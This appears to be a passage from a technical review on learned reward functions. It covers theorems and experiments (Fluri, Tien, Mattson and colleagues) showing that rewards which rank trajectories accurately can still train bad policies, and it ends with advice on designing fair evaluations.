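Even near-perfect ranking does not ensure good behaviour, because an average over pairs counts every error equally, whereas an optimiser selects the trajectory with the highest score. Suppose a learned reward ranks 1,000 trajectories correctly except that it scores the worst one highest. Only 999 of the 499,500 pairs are then in the wrong order, so the reward orders 99.8% of pairs correctly and Kendall's tau is 0.996, but an optimiser that can choose any of the 1,000 trajectories picks the worst.

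Suppose a learned reward ranks 1,000 trajectories correctly, except that it scores the worst one highest. An optimiser that searches all 1,000 will choose the worst one. If it instead chooses the highest-scoring of ten trajectories drawn at random, it will pick the worst only 1% of the time, rising to 10% with 100 draws. A random test set of 60 trajectories would leave out the worst one 94% of the time and show perfect accuracy.

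### When low error guarantees low regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, worked out when a small error in the reward guarantees a good policy. They measure the error of a learned reward R̂ as its average distance from the true reward R, relative to the range of R:

error = E[|R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)|] / (max R − min R)

The average is over the data distribution D, which gives the share of the data that falls on each state–action pair. Regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. D counts as safe for an error limit ε and a regret limit L if, for every reward with an error of at most ε, every policy that is optimal for that reward has a true regret below L.

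Their positive result requires D to give every state–action pair some probability. For any L above 0, there is then an ε small enough to make D safe. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives a sufficient condition:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × min D × L

J is a policy's expected true return, and min D is the share of the rarest pair. This limit is within a factor of √2 of the best possible. The range of J is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the range of R, so the condition requires ε to be at most min D × L/√2. With a million equally common pairs and L = 0.1, the average error ε must be below about 7 × 10⁻⁸ of the reward range, which is far lower than any realistic training run achieves.

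The main negative result is that D is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and the state-action pairs it visits make up less than ε of the data. For example, suppose a bad driving policy visits only pairs that make up 0.5% of the data, and the error limit is 1%. Raising the reward on those pairs to the maximum adds at most 0.5% to the error, so the altered reward stays within the limit. The bad policy is optimal under the altered reward because it earns the maximum at every step.

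No data distribution is safe if there are at least 1/ε bad policies and no two of them visit the same state-action pair. If the limit ε is 1%, 100 such policies are enough, because their shares of the data add up to at most 100%, so at least one policy has a share of 1% or less.

Fluri and colleagues also cover the common practice of penalising a policy for moving away from a trusted reference policy. If D covers every pair and the reference policy is not already optimal for the penalised true objective, a small enough error guarantees less regret than the reference policy has. But D is still unsafe if the pairs visited by some deterministic worst possible policy make up at most ε/(1 + C) of the data, where C depends on the environment, the policy, the regret limit and the penalty. With the penalty, the bad behaviour therefore has to be rarer in the data before the guarantee fails, but the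 guarantee can still fail.

Without a penalty, D is safe if and only if it satisfies a set of linear inequalities. Computing these inequalities requires the true reward, so someone trying to learn that reward can't use this test.

These worst-case theorems show that a low-error reward can have a terrible optimal policy, but not how often training produces such a reward. Fluri leaves that question open, and answering it requires experiments.

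### Accurate rankings that led to bad policies

Ordinary training does produce such rewards. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks on comparisons between trajectories, using the same pairwise loss as T-REX. In the three simulated tasks, a robot arm reaches for a target, feeds a person with a spoon, or scratches an itch on the person's arm. They generated trajectories by adding different amounts of random action to an expert policy, and used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs. The test set contained 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories.

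They then trained new policies on the learned and true rewards:

| Task | Test pairs in correct order | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The bad policies scored higher under the learned reward than the good ones, so poor policy training cannot explain the failures. On the reaching task, the policy trained on the learned reward had a learned return of 45.0 and a true return of −42.7, while the policy trained on the true reward had a learned return of 3.4 and a true return of −5.6.

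In the feeding task, the learned reward was higher for moving the spoon behind the person's head than for feeding them. In most training trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a decrease in the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have rewarded a decrease in the distance. Both decrease as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth.

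The reward network ranked folded-arm trajectories in the test set below successful ones, but it scored a folded, spinning arm above both, and the reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin. In the training data, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward. This caused a small error that had little effect on test accuracy. Policy training then produced speeds far beyond those in the data, and the error grew until it made up most of the return.

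Removing inputs that did not affect the true reward greatly improved the reaching policy. It did not help with feeding, because the position difference that misled the network is part of the true reward. When the network's inputs left out information about the food, the feeding policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the inputs included that information. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without it, so learning the reward may require information that the policy can do without.

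Higher test accuracy did not reliably mean a better reward either. In experiments with noisy labels, some networks with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than networks with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data. Tien and colleagues also measured the EPIC distance between learned rewards and the true reward. Rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from clean labels on the reward network's training data, but further from it on data from policy training.

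IRL from expert demonstrations usually has less varied data than these networks had, so it is at least as exposed to such errors.

### Better ranking without better policies

Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, compared several learned rewards by ranking accuracy and policy performance. The task was to push three blocks into a target zone. They learned the rewards from videos of three agents with different shapes, then used them to train policies for a fourth. To measure ranking accuracy, they ranked 400 held-out trajectories of the fourth agent by learned return and by true return.

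Most of their rewards are based on XIRL, an earlier method that trains a network to convert video frames into vectors so that corresponding moments in different videos have similar vectors. The reward increases as the current frame's vector gets closer to that of a completed task. XIRL-Buckets first groups the videos by quality and matches moments only within each group.

| Reward | Kendall's tau | Pairs in correct order | New policies |
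|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons | 0.80 | 85% | good |
| XIRL, successful videos | 0.78 | 84% | best |
| XIRL, mixed videos | 0.61 | 75% | failed |
| Classifier for completed tasks | 0.61 | 76% | poor |
| XIRL-Buckets | 0.52 | 71% | good |

The two rewards with the highest ranking accuracy in this table also trained good policies. But XIRL-Buckets, which had the lowest accuracy, trained far better policies than the two rewards just above it, so an engineer choosing among these three by ranking accuracy would have picked the wrong one.

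How the reward changes within a run helps explain these results. XIRL trained on mixed videos gave a high reward near the end of a failed run, probably because it had matched the last frames of failures with those of successes. The reward learned from comparisons jumped whenever a block entered the zone but gave little guidance in between. Policies trained on it pushed as many blocks as they could at once and did not return for the rest. The reward from XIRL trained on successful videos rose throughout the task, even while the agent was going back for more blocks, and policies trained on it outperformed those trained on the true reward.

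### Designing a fair test

A fair test of whether a learned reward scores good trajectories above bad ones would start by holding out whole trajectories. If the data is split by pair or by clip, clips from the same run can end up in both the training and test sets. The network could then recognise the run without having learned what makes it good.

The trajectories should also have the same length and start state. Otherwise, a constant added to the reward or the potential of the start state could affect the ranking. On tasks where good runs are short, such as mountain car, the experimenter can let every run continue to the same time limit and keep counting the learned reward after the goal is reached.

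The test set should include near misses as well as random and expert behaviour. For a feeding task, delivering an empty spoon is a harder test of the reward than flailing the arm. Krack and colleagues found that their network could not detect exactly when an object slipped from the gripper, because the image hardly changes at that moment even though the true reward drops sharply. Evaluations should report accuracy separately for each level of quality, since an average over easy pairs can hide errors among random trajectories.

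Finally, the test should include trajectories from policies trained on the learned reward. These are the ones most likely to contain its worst errors. The studies differ in how much of this they did:

| Study | Held-out trajectories | Matched lengths and starts | Intermediate quality | Policies trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, classification | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
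| Garg and colleagues | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Krack and colleagues, rank correlation | yes | compared steps within one run | no | no |
| Tien and colleagues | yes | not reported | yes | yes, in a separate comparison |
| Mattson and colleagues | yes | not reported | yes | not in the ranking test |

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on trajectories better than those in its training data. This was also harder than an ordinary held-out test, but the trajectories did not come from optimising the learned reward.

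When no true reward exists, people can compare the new policy's runs with held-out demonstrations without knowing which is which, and the experimenter can check whether the learned reward ranks them the same way. Looking at the ten highest-scoring trajectories would expose the error in the 1,000-trajectory example. Adding such failures to the training data can correct the learned reward, but the next test then needs a new policy trained on the corrected version.
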